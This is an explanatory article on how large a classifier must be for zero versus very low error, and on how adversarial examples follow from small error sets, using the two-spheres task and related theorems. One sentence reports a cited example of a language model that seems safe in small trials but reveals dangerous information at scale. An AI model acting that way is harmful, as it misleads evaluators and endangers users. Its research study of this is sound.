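# Model size for zero error and for low error, and why forcing a fixed model to zero error can make it brittle

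## Error, capacity and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or emails into spam and not spam. In machine learning, the program learns its sorting rule from examples that people have labelled. A training procedure adjusts the parameters of a model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model's answers agree with the labels. For images, the model is usually a neural network, which is built from layers of simple units and may have anywhere from thousands to billions of parameters.

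Two lines of research complicate the goal of zero errors. One suggests that a network may have to be larger to make no mistakes than to make extremely few. The other finds that a network that reproduces every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, can become easy to fool with slight changes to its input. These findings concern different kinds of error, which need to be defined first.

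### Training error and test error

Suppose a network has to sort small colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats, dogs and trucks. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 images that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) also use to explain the basic ideas in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The network trains on 50,000 of the photographs, and its developers hold back the other 10,000. Suppose also that 500 of the training labels are wrong, so that some dogs are labelled "cat". The number 500 is made up, but CIFAR-10 does contain wrong labels, as does MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found some in both datasets by inspecting by hand the training images that some of their networks got wrong. Researchers call wrong labels label noise, and their share, 1%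 in this example, the noise rate.

Training error is the share of training examples on which the model's answer differs from the label. A network that disagrees with 250 of 50,000 labels has a training error of 0.5%. A model with zero training error fits its data exactly, or interpolates it. This can mean reproducing mistakes in the labels. If 500 of the 50,000 photographs are mislabelled, a network that recognises every photograph correctly has a training error of 1%, while one with zero training error gives those 500 the wrong name.

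Test error is the probability that the model is wrong about a new input from the same source as the training data, or P[f(X) ≠ Y], where X is a randomly drawn photograph, Y its label and f the model. Nobody knows the full distribution of photographs, so developers estimate this probability from the 10,000 held-out images. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the probability the "true risk" to distinguish it from the estimate. The term "test error" is often used for both, which causes few problems until the error is close to zero.

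Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network with zero training error can be a good classifier or a useless one. They trained a network of about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with the original labels and none of the usual aids to generalisation. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on held-out ones. When they trained the same kind of network on random labels, training accuracy was still 100%, but held-out accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten categories would give.

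Label noise also limits how low the test error can go. Suppose the same careless annotators also labelled the held-out photographs, and their mistakes follow no pattern. Then even a classifier that recognises every animal disagrees with 1% of the labels. Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a model that fits such data exactly has zero training error, but its test error cannot fall below the Bayes error, however many examples it is trained on.

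If someone has cleaned the held-out labels, the lowest achievable test error may be zero, but the exactly fitted network has still learned 500 wrong answers. Their effect depends on how far each one spreads to neighbouring photographs. In principle, they need not spread at all. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that is wrong only at the exact mislabelled training points. A new photograph would almost never coincide with one of those points, so this classifier would have both zero training error and zero test error. Real networks do not confine their errors to those points.

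A network's capacity is the richness of the set of functions that a model of its design and size can represent. If each input consists of only two numbers, it can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. A model that can only draw straight lines between two categories of dots has low capacity, one that can also draw quadratic curves has more, and one that can draw polynomial curves of any degree can separate the dots however they are labelled. For neural networks, capacity grows with size, and researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters or the width of the layers, but these are only proxies. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, yet its capacity is infinite by one standard measure, because a suitable α makes the curve wiggle fast enough to fit any labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of points.

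Training may also be unable to reach some of the functions that a network could represent, which would make its effective capacity smaller than its nominal capacity. But in the random-label experiment, ordinary training still enabled the network to memorise 50,000 meaningless labels.

### What a clean test leaves open

Even if the photograph classifier gets all 10,000 held-out images right, and their labels are correct, its error rate on new images could still be above zero. A model with error rate p gets through n independent trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 images. A perfect score on this test is therefore good evidence that the classifier's error rate is below 0.03%, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. At an error rate of 0.03%, a service that sorts a billion photographs would make about 300,000 mistakes.

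Gaps this large between testing and use are common. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) contrasts the thousands or millions of inputs developers might use to evaluate an AI system with the billions it may receive afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model that produces only safe responses in a small trial but reveals dangerous information when it later handles billions of requests.

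A larger test set can lower the upper limit on a network's error rate, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested one network on 20 million random inputs from an artificial task and saw no mistakes. They described its error rate as unknown, since the test gave them only an upper limit. They then found mistakes by starting from a random input and changing it in small steps, each in the direction that made the network's answer worse, while keeping it a legitimate input of the same category. Any of the inputs they found this way could have come up in the random test, but such inputs were so rare that none did.

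### Small changes chosen on purpose

Geometry is the easiest way to see why a search succeeds where 20 million random draws fail. A computer stores each photograph in the running example as 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions, each belonging to one category. The decision boundary is the surface where the model's answer changes. Altering a photograph moves its point. If the boundary is close in some direction, a short move in that direction changes the answer, even though the picture may look the same to a person.

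*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. Much of the technical literature uses a narrower sense, in which the attacker starts from an input that the model gets right and may change it only slightly. This narrower sense is the relevant one for questions about capacity and exact fitting. Authors differ in how they measure the size of the change. Some limit the largest change to any single number in the input, while others limit the straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one. A result in one measure does not automatically carry over to the other.

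Adversarial error is the probability that some change within a stated limit makes the model wrong about a fresh input. Sanyal and colleagues write it as the probability that some point z within a distance γ of the input X has f(z) ≠ Y, where Y is the correct label for X. This definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct label. Adversarial error can never be lower than test error, because making no change is also within the limit. But it can be much higher. The definitions allow a network to have a test error of 5% and an adversarial error of 95%, even when the limit permits only changes that people would hardly notice.

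Adversarial error is harder to measure than test error because it requires finding the worst change, which is computationally intractable in general. Researchers use approximate searches instead, and these can miss damaging changes, so published figures tend to understate the true adversarial error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that better attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

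A model is brittle, as the term is used here, if it is right about typical inputs but wrong after small, deliberately chosen changes to them. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, note that neural networks generally withstand random disturbances of their inputs, and that random sampling seldom finds an adversarial example, while a targeted search finds one easily. An ordinary test can therefore miss brittleness altogether, even if it adds random noise to the inputs.

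Another way to describe this weakness is by the distance from a typical input to the nearest input the model gets wrong. The model's error set contains all the inputs it gets wrong, and its test error is the probability that a random input falls in that set. An error set can have a tiny probability and still lie close to nearly every input, just as roads cover a small part of a country's land but few houses are far from one.

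### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case against treating zero error as the default goal runs as follows.

1. Making no errors at all takes more capacity than making very few.
2. Whatever errors remain lie close to most inputs.
3. A model of fixed size that training pushes to an exact fit pays for it in robustness.
4. Developers therefore have to choose an error target, and zero is not automatically the right one.

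Steps 1 and 2 come from *Adversarial Spheres*, a paper that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, first circulated in January 2018 and retitled later that year. The paper studies an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. Step 2 is a theorem for that task and holds for any model. Step 1 is less well established. The researchers infer it from a simplified model and from the behaviour of a network too small to separate the spheres perfectly, and they say only that the size needed for very low test error "may be significantly smaller" than the size needed for none. They were also cautious about real photographs, where their early experiments pointed to a more complicated relation between error and robustness.

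Both steps are about test error, and step 2 applies only if some error remains. Later summaries sometimes omit this condition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) credits the spheres paper with the first attempt to explain adversarial examples by high-dimensional geometry, but wrongly describes the result as covering "even an optimal classifier". A classifier that separates the spheres perfectly has an empty error set, so there are no errors for other points to lie near. One of the networks in the original experiments had an empty error set. Step 1 matters to the argument because it gives a reason why some error might remain, namely that the network may be too small to remove it.

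Step 3 concerns training error rather than test error, and it rests mainly on other people's work. In 2018 Belkin and colleagues argued that fitting the training data exactly inevitably produces adversarial examples if the labels contain any noise. Sanyal and colleagues supported the claim with experiments on neural networks and a theorem for data that fall into tight clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the clustering assumption, but their general theorem can require far more data than any real image collection contains.

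None of these three results requires the model to be small, but size matters in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). The paper proves that, for a broad class of noisy data, a model with barely enough parameters to fit its examples must have an output that changes steeply over short distances, and that a smooth fit takes many times more parameters. The proof depends on the noise, because without it a small model might happen to contain a function that is both smooth and perfectly accurate. Step 3 is therefore best supported where some labels are wrong, and has not been proved for every model with zero training error. Theorists are still extending the smoothness result, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes versions for more general data and for other ways of scoring a model's mistakes.

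The advice in steps 2 and 3 does not conflict, because the spheres result concerns test error and the label-noise results concern training error. On the spheres, lowering the test error is the only way to make a model substantially more robust. The work on label noise implies that driving the training error to zero makes a model less robust. The photograph classifier can lower its test error by getting better at recognising dogs, which leaves fewer mistakes for an attacker to find. If it memorises the 500 wrong labels to lower its training error from 1% to zero, it adds 500 new mistakes among photographs it would otherwise have got right.

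Step 4 is a practical inference, not a theorem. If eliminating the last fraction of a percent of error requires more capacity or reduces robustness, someone has to decide how low an error is acceptable, and for which of the two errors. Bubeck and Sellke mention the option of stopping training once the model's error reaches the noise level. For the photograph classifier, that would mean a training error near 1%. But the 500 examples it still gets wrong may not be the 500 with the wrong labels, because some may be correctly labelled photographs of unusual dogs.

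## How large a network must be to separate two spheres

The evidence that zero error takes a larger network than low error comes from a task simple enough to solve by hand. Each input is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius R = 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from. Gilmer and colleagues, who devised the task, describe their choice of 1.3 as somewhat arbitrary and did not explore in detail how the gap between the spheres affects the results.

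The Bayes error on this task is zero, because every label is correct and a boundary at radius 1.15 separates the spheres with a gap on each side. Any errors must therefore come from the network or its training. Because the best possible answer is known, the task can also be used to measure how close a method comes to it. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses the same two spheres to compare the robustness that its method guarantees with the optimum. Researchers can also generate as much new training data as they like, which they can't do with photographs.

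### A network with an ellipsoid for a boundary

Most neural networks have decision boundaries too complicated to write down. Gilmer and colleagues therefore analysed a simpler design, the quadratic network. It has one layer of h hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the n inputs and squares it. The output adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a number b:

ŷ(x) = w‖Wx‖² + b

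Here W is the matrix of weights, with h rows and n columns, and ‖Wx‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of h weighted sums. A positive output means "outer sphere" and a negative one means "inner sphere". Training adjusts nh + 2 parameters.

The boundary consists of the points where the output is zero. A standard result of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, breaks down what any table of weights does to a point. It rotates the point, stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular axes, and rotates the result. The last rotation has no effect on length. If z₁, …, zₙ are the point's coordinates along those axes and s₁, …, sₙ are the stretching factors, then ‖Wx‖² = Σ sᵢ²zᵢ². Setting the output to zero and dividing by −b gives

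Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where αᵢ = w sᵢ²/(−b).

This is the equation of an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with a half-width of 1/√αᵢ along axis i. So the network's accuracy depends only on the n numbers αᵢ, even though it may have millions of weights.

The network makes no errors when its ellipsoid encloses the inner sphere and fits inside the outer one. At the point where axis i meets the inner sphere, the sum Σ αᵢzᵢ² equals αᵢ, so if αᵢ is above 1, the network wrongly places that point outside the ellipsoid. At the matching point on the outer sphere, the sum is R²αᵢ, so if αᵢ is below 1/R², the network wrongly places that point inside. Everywhere else on the inner sphere the sum is a weighted average of the αᵢ, and on the outer sphere it is R² times such an average, so checking the axes is enough. The network is therefore perfect if and only if every αᵢ lies between 1/R², which is about 0.592, and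 1.

A network with fewer than n hidden units cannot meet this condition. Setting its h weighted sums to zero gives h equations in n unknowns, so with h < n there is always some direction v in which all the sums are zero. The corresponding αᵢ is then zero, and the ellipsoid becomes a tube that extends without end along v. At the point of the outer sphere in direction v, the network gives the same output as at the common centre of the spheres, and therefore classifies the point as inner. Outer points close to it produce nearly the same output and are also misclassified, so the error set has a probability above zero, however small. Zero error therefore needs at least n hidden units, and n are enough because each can square one coordinate. In 2,000 dimensions this means 2,000 units and about four million parameters.

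The lower limit does not depend on the squaring. If a network's first layer computes fewer than n weighted sums, then whatever its later layers do, the network gives the same output at v and Rv, which lie on different spheres. The same holds for nearby pairs of points, so the network always makes some errors.

### How few coordinates are enough for a low error

The directions that don't affect the model's output matter much less if the goal is only a low error rate. For example, a model could add up the squares of only k of the n coordinates and compare the sum with a threshold. In many dimensions, a random point's squared length is usually spread fairly evenly over its coordinates, so a sample of them gives a good estimate of the full squared length.

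On the inner sphere, all n squares add up to 1. The sum of k of them is therefore k/n on average, with a variance of about 2k(n − k)/n³. On the outer sphere the average and the standard deviation are both R² times larger. Suppose that both sums follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let q be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the target error. It is 2.33 for an error of 1%, 4.75 for one in a million and 7.65 for 10⁻¹⁴. The model meets the target on both spheres if the threshold can sit q standard deviations above the inner average and q below the outer one. The smallest k that leaves enough room satisfies

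(R² − 1)k/n = q(R² + 1)√(2k(n − k)/n³),

which gives

k ≈ nc/(n + c), where c = 2q²((R² + 1)/(R² − 1))².

For R = 1.3, c is about 30.4q². The table gives the number of coordinates the model needs in spaces of different dimension.

| Target error | n = 500 | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 124 | 152 | 162 | 164 |
| One in a million | 289 | 511 | 643 | 682 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 390 | 942 | 1,510 | 1,748 |
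| Zero | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

In 2,000 dimensions, the model can ignore more than half of its input and still make only one mistake in a hundred trillion. As n grows, the number of coordinates needed for a fixed error rate levels off near c, which is about 165, 687 and 1,779 for the three targets. Zero error still requires all n coordinates, so the gap grows without limit. Statisticians use a formula of the same form to choose sample sizes for opinion polls. About a thousand respondents are enough for a large town or a whole country, though ruling out error requires asking everyone.

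These figures use a normal approximation from Gilmer and colleagues, who warn that it may be inaccurate for very rare events. It works well here, since the exact distribution of the sum, a beta distribution, gives error rates of the same order of magnitude for the three targets at n = 2,000. Without the simplification made above, the paper's formula gives 972 instead of 942.

The paper's own example is less dependable. In the first version, the model reaches an error of 10⁻¹⁴ in 3,000 dimensions while ignoring half of the input. In the last version, it reaches the same error in 2,000 dimensions while ignoring 62%. The formula gives about 63% ignored at 3,000 dimensions and 53% at 2,000, so each version may have paired the dimension of one case with the percentage of the other.

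The simplified model keeps k coordinates and discards the rest, and a cleverer choice of k measurements would not change the conclusion. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), a set of high-dimensional points can be mapped to far fewer dimensions with the distances between them almost unchanged. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2016) recounts the original proof, which rotates the points at random and keeps the first few coordinates. The simplified model does the same without the rotation.

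There is also a limit on how well any such compression can work. *A Derandomized Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2010) covers every way of reducing n numbers to k weighted sums, for n above 2k. For a random point on the unit sphere, the squared length computed from those sums is off by more than ε with probability at least exp(−O(kε² + 1)), where the O hides a constant. On the two spheres, the largest relative error that a classifier can tolerate is (R² − 1)/(R² + 1), or about 0.26, and its reciprocal appears in c. Therefore, no choice of weights can make the error fall faster than exponentially in k, and the error cannot reach zero while k is below n/2. The theorem is for small ε and leaves its constant unspecified, so it supports the form of the calculation but not the numbers in the table. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) later proved an optimal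 lower limit that also covers every choice of weights.

Gilmer and colleagues checked that training can find such a solution. They trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. This is half the size needed for zero error and leaves at least 1,000 blind directions. The network's estimated error was 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer, or about one mistake in two billion overall. With k = 1,000 and the best threshold, the simplified model would get roughly 10⁻¹⁶ or slightly more on each sphere. The trained network's boundary was probably somewhat too far out, since its error was much higher on the outer sphere.

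They are reasonably cautious in saying that the network needed for zero error "may be significantly larger". The rank argument shows how many units a quadratic network needs for zero error, but the evidence about low error comes from one trained example and from estimates of events far too rare to observe. For photographs, they suggested only that a large enough network trained on an extremely large set of images might become perfect.

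### Enough units but too little data

Having enough units does not guarantee a perfect network. In 500 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units has twice as many as it needs. When Gilmer and colleagues trained one on about 50 million random points, using fresh points at every step, every αᵢ ended up in the correct range. When they trained the same design on repeated passes through a fixed set of one million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but most of its αᵢ were outside the correct range, so it had errors in hundreds of directions. The number outside the range is 325 of 500 in the text of the paper's last version, but 394 in the first version and in a caption kept in the last.

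The paper's error formula explains how so many wrong numbers can add up to an accurate network. One way to pick a random point on the inner sphere is to draw n independent normal variables u₁, …, uₙ and divide them all by the length of the list. The point falls outside the ellipsoid, and the network gets it wrong, when

Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0.

This sum has mean μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance σ² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². With many dimensions it is close to normal, so the error on the inner sphere is about Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For an accurate network, μ is far below zero. (These formulas follow the appendix. The main text has a misprint that leaves out the square on σ and a minus sign.) For the outer sphere, R²αᵢ replaces αᵢ, and the error is 1 − Φ(μ/σ).

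Only totals over all directions enter the formula, so values that are too high can offset values that are too low. For example, a network in 500 dimensions could have half of its αᵢ at 1.1 and the other half at 0.5, all outside the correct range. On the inner sphere, μ is then −100 and σ is about 11.4, so the estimated error is near 10⁻¹⁸. The error on the outer sphere is even lower. Ordinary accuracy depends on the αᵢ averaging about 0.8, the middle of the correct range, and not varying too much. The room for error in individual values grows with the number of dimensions.

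The network trained on a million points had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. At that rate, a new sample of a million points would contain 0.00001 errors on average. The training set therefore almost certainly contained no misclassified point to reveal the problem, and the training error was zero.

Training continues past that point because the loss also depends on how confident the network is in each answer. With unlimited data, no direction is more informative than any other, so the average loss is lower when the αᵢ are equal. In a fixed sample, some directions happen to separate the two classes slightly better than others, and weighting those directions more heavily can lower the loss. A quadratic boundary in 500 dimensions has about 125,000 adjustable numbers once duplicates are removed, so a million examples provide only eight per number. Gilmer and colleagues found that further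 training can introduce errors into a network that starts out perfect.

More common designs could still make errors even with unlimited training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a weighted sum if it is positive and output zero otherwise. The network whose errors did not show up in 20 million random tests had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs each and was trained on 50 million fresh points in 500 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues could train ReLU networks of this kind to have no findable errors only up to about 60 dimensions. Their experiment does not settle whether the network was too small or whether training failed to find a perfect solution that the network could have represented.

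### A classifier with one parameter

A much simpler program solves the task perfectly by comparing the length of the input vector with a threshold. The threshold is its only parameter, and any value between 1 and 1.3 gives zero error in any number of dimensions. This program therefore needs no more parameters for zero error than for low error, so the task alone can't explain why the quadratic network does.

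The program arguably has the answer built in, but so, to some extent, does the quadratic network, whose units compute exactly the squares that the length formula requires. ReLUs have to approximate each square with straight segments. In 500 dimensions, 35 segments per coordinate keep the total error small enough to separate the spheres perfectly, which takes 17,500 units in one hidden layer. A smaller ReLU network may exist, but the example shows how much the size needed for perfect separation depends on the type of unit.

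The length-based program is also consistent with the rank argument, because it reads all n coordinates. The task itself requires a perfect classifier to use at least n weighted sums of the input, though a very accurate one can use fewer. The number of parameters a model must learn to use those sums depends on its design.

A single bias, a constant added to one of a network's weighted sums, can matter more than any amount of width. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by 1.3 multiplies its output by 1.3. The output therefore has the same sign at matching points on the inner and outer spheres, so the network misclassifies half of all points even if it is infinitely wide. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied networks with a small bias on the final output. On spheres of radius 1 and 1.11 in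 100 dimensions, an infinitely wide network could fit its training points exactly and yet misclassify every one of them when they were moved straight across to the other sphere. Increasing either the output bias or the amount of training data was enough to fix this. They traced the problem to a network design that favours a point's direction over its distance from the centre, and saw the same effect of the bias in an ordinary network with layers of 1,000 units.

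The required size also depends on depth. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, studied how large a network must be to tell whether a point lies inside a ball in n dimensions. With two hidden layers, the required size grows only polynomially with n and the desired accuracy. With one hidden layer, the width must grow exponentially with n to get the average squared error below a level proportional to 1/n⁴. When they trained networks on 500,000 points in 100 dimensions, the deeper network learned the ball quite well, and shallower ones did clearly worse even when they were much larger. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent can learn such balls in a suitable architecture with polynomial amounts of data, units and time.

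Going from low to very low error can therefore require a much larger increase in size for the shallower design than for the quadratic network. The exponential size requirement doesn't carry over to the two spheres, because Safran and Shamir's proof uses a specially constructed distribution of points, some of which may lie right at the edge of the ball, whereas the spheres leave an empty gap where the network's output can change gradually. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, found that a network with one hidden layer can approximate such gradual functions of a point's length with a width that is polynomial in the dimension if the accuracy is fixed, or polynomial in the accuracy if the dimension is fixed, but generally not in both. The squared length is an exception that needs only polynomial width in both, which is why the 17,500-unit construction works.

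Other methods do not learn weights for the individual coordinates. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) uses the distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. If a program links all points less than about 1.49 apart, the inner points form one dense cluster and the outer points stay isolated. A new point is classified as inner if it joins the cluster. Garg and colleagues proved that this method needs only a modest number of examples, withstands small deliberate changes to the input, and misclassifies a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. That share is still not zero, because an outer point directly above a stored inner point is only 0.3 away from it and is wrongly linked to the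 cluster.

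## Why a very small error rate still leaves mistakes near most inputs

A network with too few units to separate the two spheres misclassifies some inputs, though perhaps only one in a trillion. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest mistake. The limit depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions.

### Most of the sphere lies near the equator

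Any point on a sphere of radius 1 can be the north pole, and the height of other points is measured along the axis through it, with the equator at height zero. On an ordinary globe, the heights of random points are spread evenly from pole to pole. In n dimensions, the height is one of n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so its square averages 1/n. For large n, heights roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.045, and 95% of the sphere lies within about five degrees of latitude of the equator, whichever point is the pole. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

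A cap is the region around the north pole above some latitude. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere's surface begins at 78.5 degrees north on a globe, but at about 6 degrees north in 500 dimensions, because so little of the surface lies at higher latitudes there. A typical point lies near the equator, so it is only about 6 degrees from the cap.

### Why a cap is the best case

If a model's errors do not form a cap, they are closer to the average point than a cap of the same size would be. Suppose the error set is widened to include every point within a distance t of an error. The share of the sphere still outside is the probability that a random point is more than t away from the nearest error. Adding up this probability over all values of t gives the average distance to the nearest error. Under an isoperimetric inequality that Gilmer and colleagues take from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss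 and Milman, a cap grows less than any other set of its size when widened. It therefore leaves the most points outside at every t and has the greatest average distance. A scattered set has more edge, much as an irregular country has a longer border than a round one of the same area, and widening the set adds points along all of that edge.

What remains is to find the distance for a cap. If the cap begins at height α/√n, a random point falls in it with probability of about 1 − Φ(α), so an error rate μ corresponds to α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. A typical point has a height near zero and must climb α/√n to reach the cap. For short climbs, this is almost the same as the straight-line distance. So for any model with error rate μ on the inner sphere,

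average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

(The published proof sketch has an extra factor of √2, which is too large for caps that begin this low. Gilmer and colleagues leave it out of the curve they plot, and that curve matches the distances they measured from a million random points to actual caps.)

| Error rate | n = 500 | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
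| One in a million | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

For comparison, two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. Raising that limit to 1 would take an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵². The limit does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero.

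That jump is why capacity matters for robustness on this task. In 2,000 dimensions, the quadratic network with half the units it needed for zero error had an estimated error rate of 10⁻⁹ on the outer sphere. Distances there are 1.3 times as long as on the inner sphere, so the average point was at most about 0.17 from an error. Reducing the error rate further would not have moved the errors far away unless it reached zero.

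Conversely, at a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, at least 95% of the errors lie within 0.045 of a point that the model gets right. Because nearly every error is this close to a correctly classified point, Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the spheres are not a special class of errors. A defender therefore cannot expect to find a feature that reveals tampering.

### Trained networks compared with the bound

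The ReLU network that made no errors on 20 million random points still had errors very close to most of them. Gilmer and colleagues searched from random points on the inner sphere and found the nearest error 0.18 away on average. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, so a typical point was much closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

This network did somewhat worse than the geometry requires. It made no errors on 10 million test points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there was probably below 3 in 10 million. A cap covering that fraction of the sphere would be at least 0.22 from the average point. The network's shortfall may be larger than measured, because the search can miss the nearest error and so overstate the distance to it.

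In a broader experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks in 500 dimensions, using three designs: the quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units, a ReLU network with two layers of 1,000, and a ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 and 29 million parameters. They trained each design four times at each training-set size (1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 and unlimited examples) and measured error rate and distance at several points during training. All the measurements lay close to the theoretical curve, with a few slightly above it because of noise in the estimates. So at a given error rate, a differently shaped boundary could have increased the distance only slightly. But they estimated each error rate from a million random points, so the comparison doesn't cover rates far below one in a million.

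The bound is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest mistake. A low error rate does not guarantee any minimum distance, since the errors could be tiny specks scattered everywhere. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* describes a way to remove such specks. The method divides the space into cells narrower than the gap between the classes, and gives every point in a cell the answer that the original model gives most often there. The distance it guarantees shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is faster than the upper limit's 1/√n.

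### Other distributions

Real inputs don't lie on spheres, so theorists have looked for weaker conditions that lead to the same conclusion. Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the sphere with a condition on how the inputs of one class are spread. It must be possible to turn the class's distribution P into any other distribution Q by moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 KL(Q‖P)). Here KL, the relative entropy, measures how much Q differs from P, and σ is a constant that Dohmatob interprets as the natural noise level of the class.

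Let Q be P restricted to the error set. The relative entropy is then ln(1/μ), where μ is the error rate on that class. Moving P onto Q moves every input to an error, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most σ√(2 ln(1/μ)). (Dohmatob's bound has an additional term, σ√(π/2), which is unnecessary here.) On the unit sphere σ is about 1/√n, so a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions gives an upper bound of 0.14, slightly looser than the cap bound of 0.10.

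Dohmatob's condition holds for normal distributions, for uniform distributions on surfaces that curve like a sphere, and for smooth transformations of either, but not for a class made up of separate clusters. Even when it holds, the result is worrying only if σ is small compared with the distances between classes.

Dohmatob also states a version for attackers who may change every number in the input slightly, with a limit smaller by a factor of √n. This version can't be right in general. Suppose inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions and a model errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. Its error rate is 1%, and an attacker has to raise the first coordinate of a typical input by about 2.33, because changing the other 783 has no effect. Dohmatob's formula would put the average change needed at 0.15 or less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans proved the correct limit for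 this case in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), and it does not shrink as the dimension grows.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start from a different assumption, that each class is spread widely over the space of possible inputs. On the unit sphere, let V be the greatest density of a class relative to an even spread, and suppose the model assigns that class to at most half of the sphere. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance t of a point with a different answer, with probability at least

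1 − V√(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)t²/2),

where distance is measured along the surface. If two classes each fill one half of a sphere in 500 dimensions, V is 2, and more than 99.99% of points are within 0.2 of a different answer.

The theorem does not depend on test error and applies even to a perfect model, because the nearby point may truly belong to the other class. In the example of the two halves, the correct answer changes at the equator, and nearly every point lies close to the equator. The theorem thus shows that most inputs are near a boundary, but not necessarily near a mistake.

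Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images, which are points in a cube because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, more than 99% of their members would lie within a straight-line distance of 1 from a point that gets a different answer. For comparison, the diagonal of a cube in 3,072 dimensions is about 55 long. However, real images occupy a tiny fraction of the cube, and the guarantee weakens as a class becomes more densely packed.

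The researchers' own experiment shows that the number of dimensions alone does not determine how easily a classifier can be fooled. They enlarged the MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension but leaves the task unchanged. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the size of the image. Ordinary networks nonetheless became easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attribute to training, while networks trained to resist attacks followed the predicted scaling. CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 dimensions, were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 3,136.

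*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applied the isoperimetric approach to convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights. Such a result depends on the network, whereas the cap bound holds for any model.

### Digits and photographs

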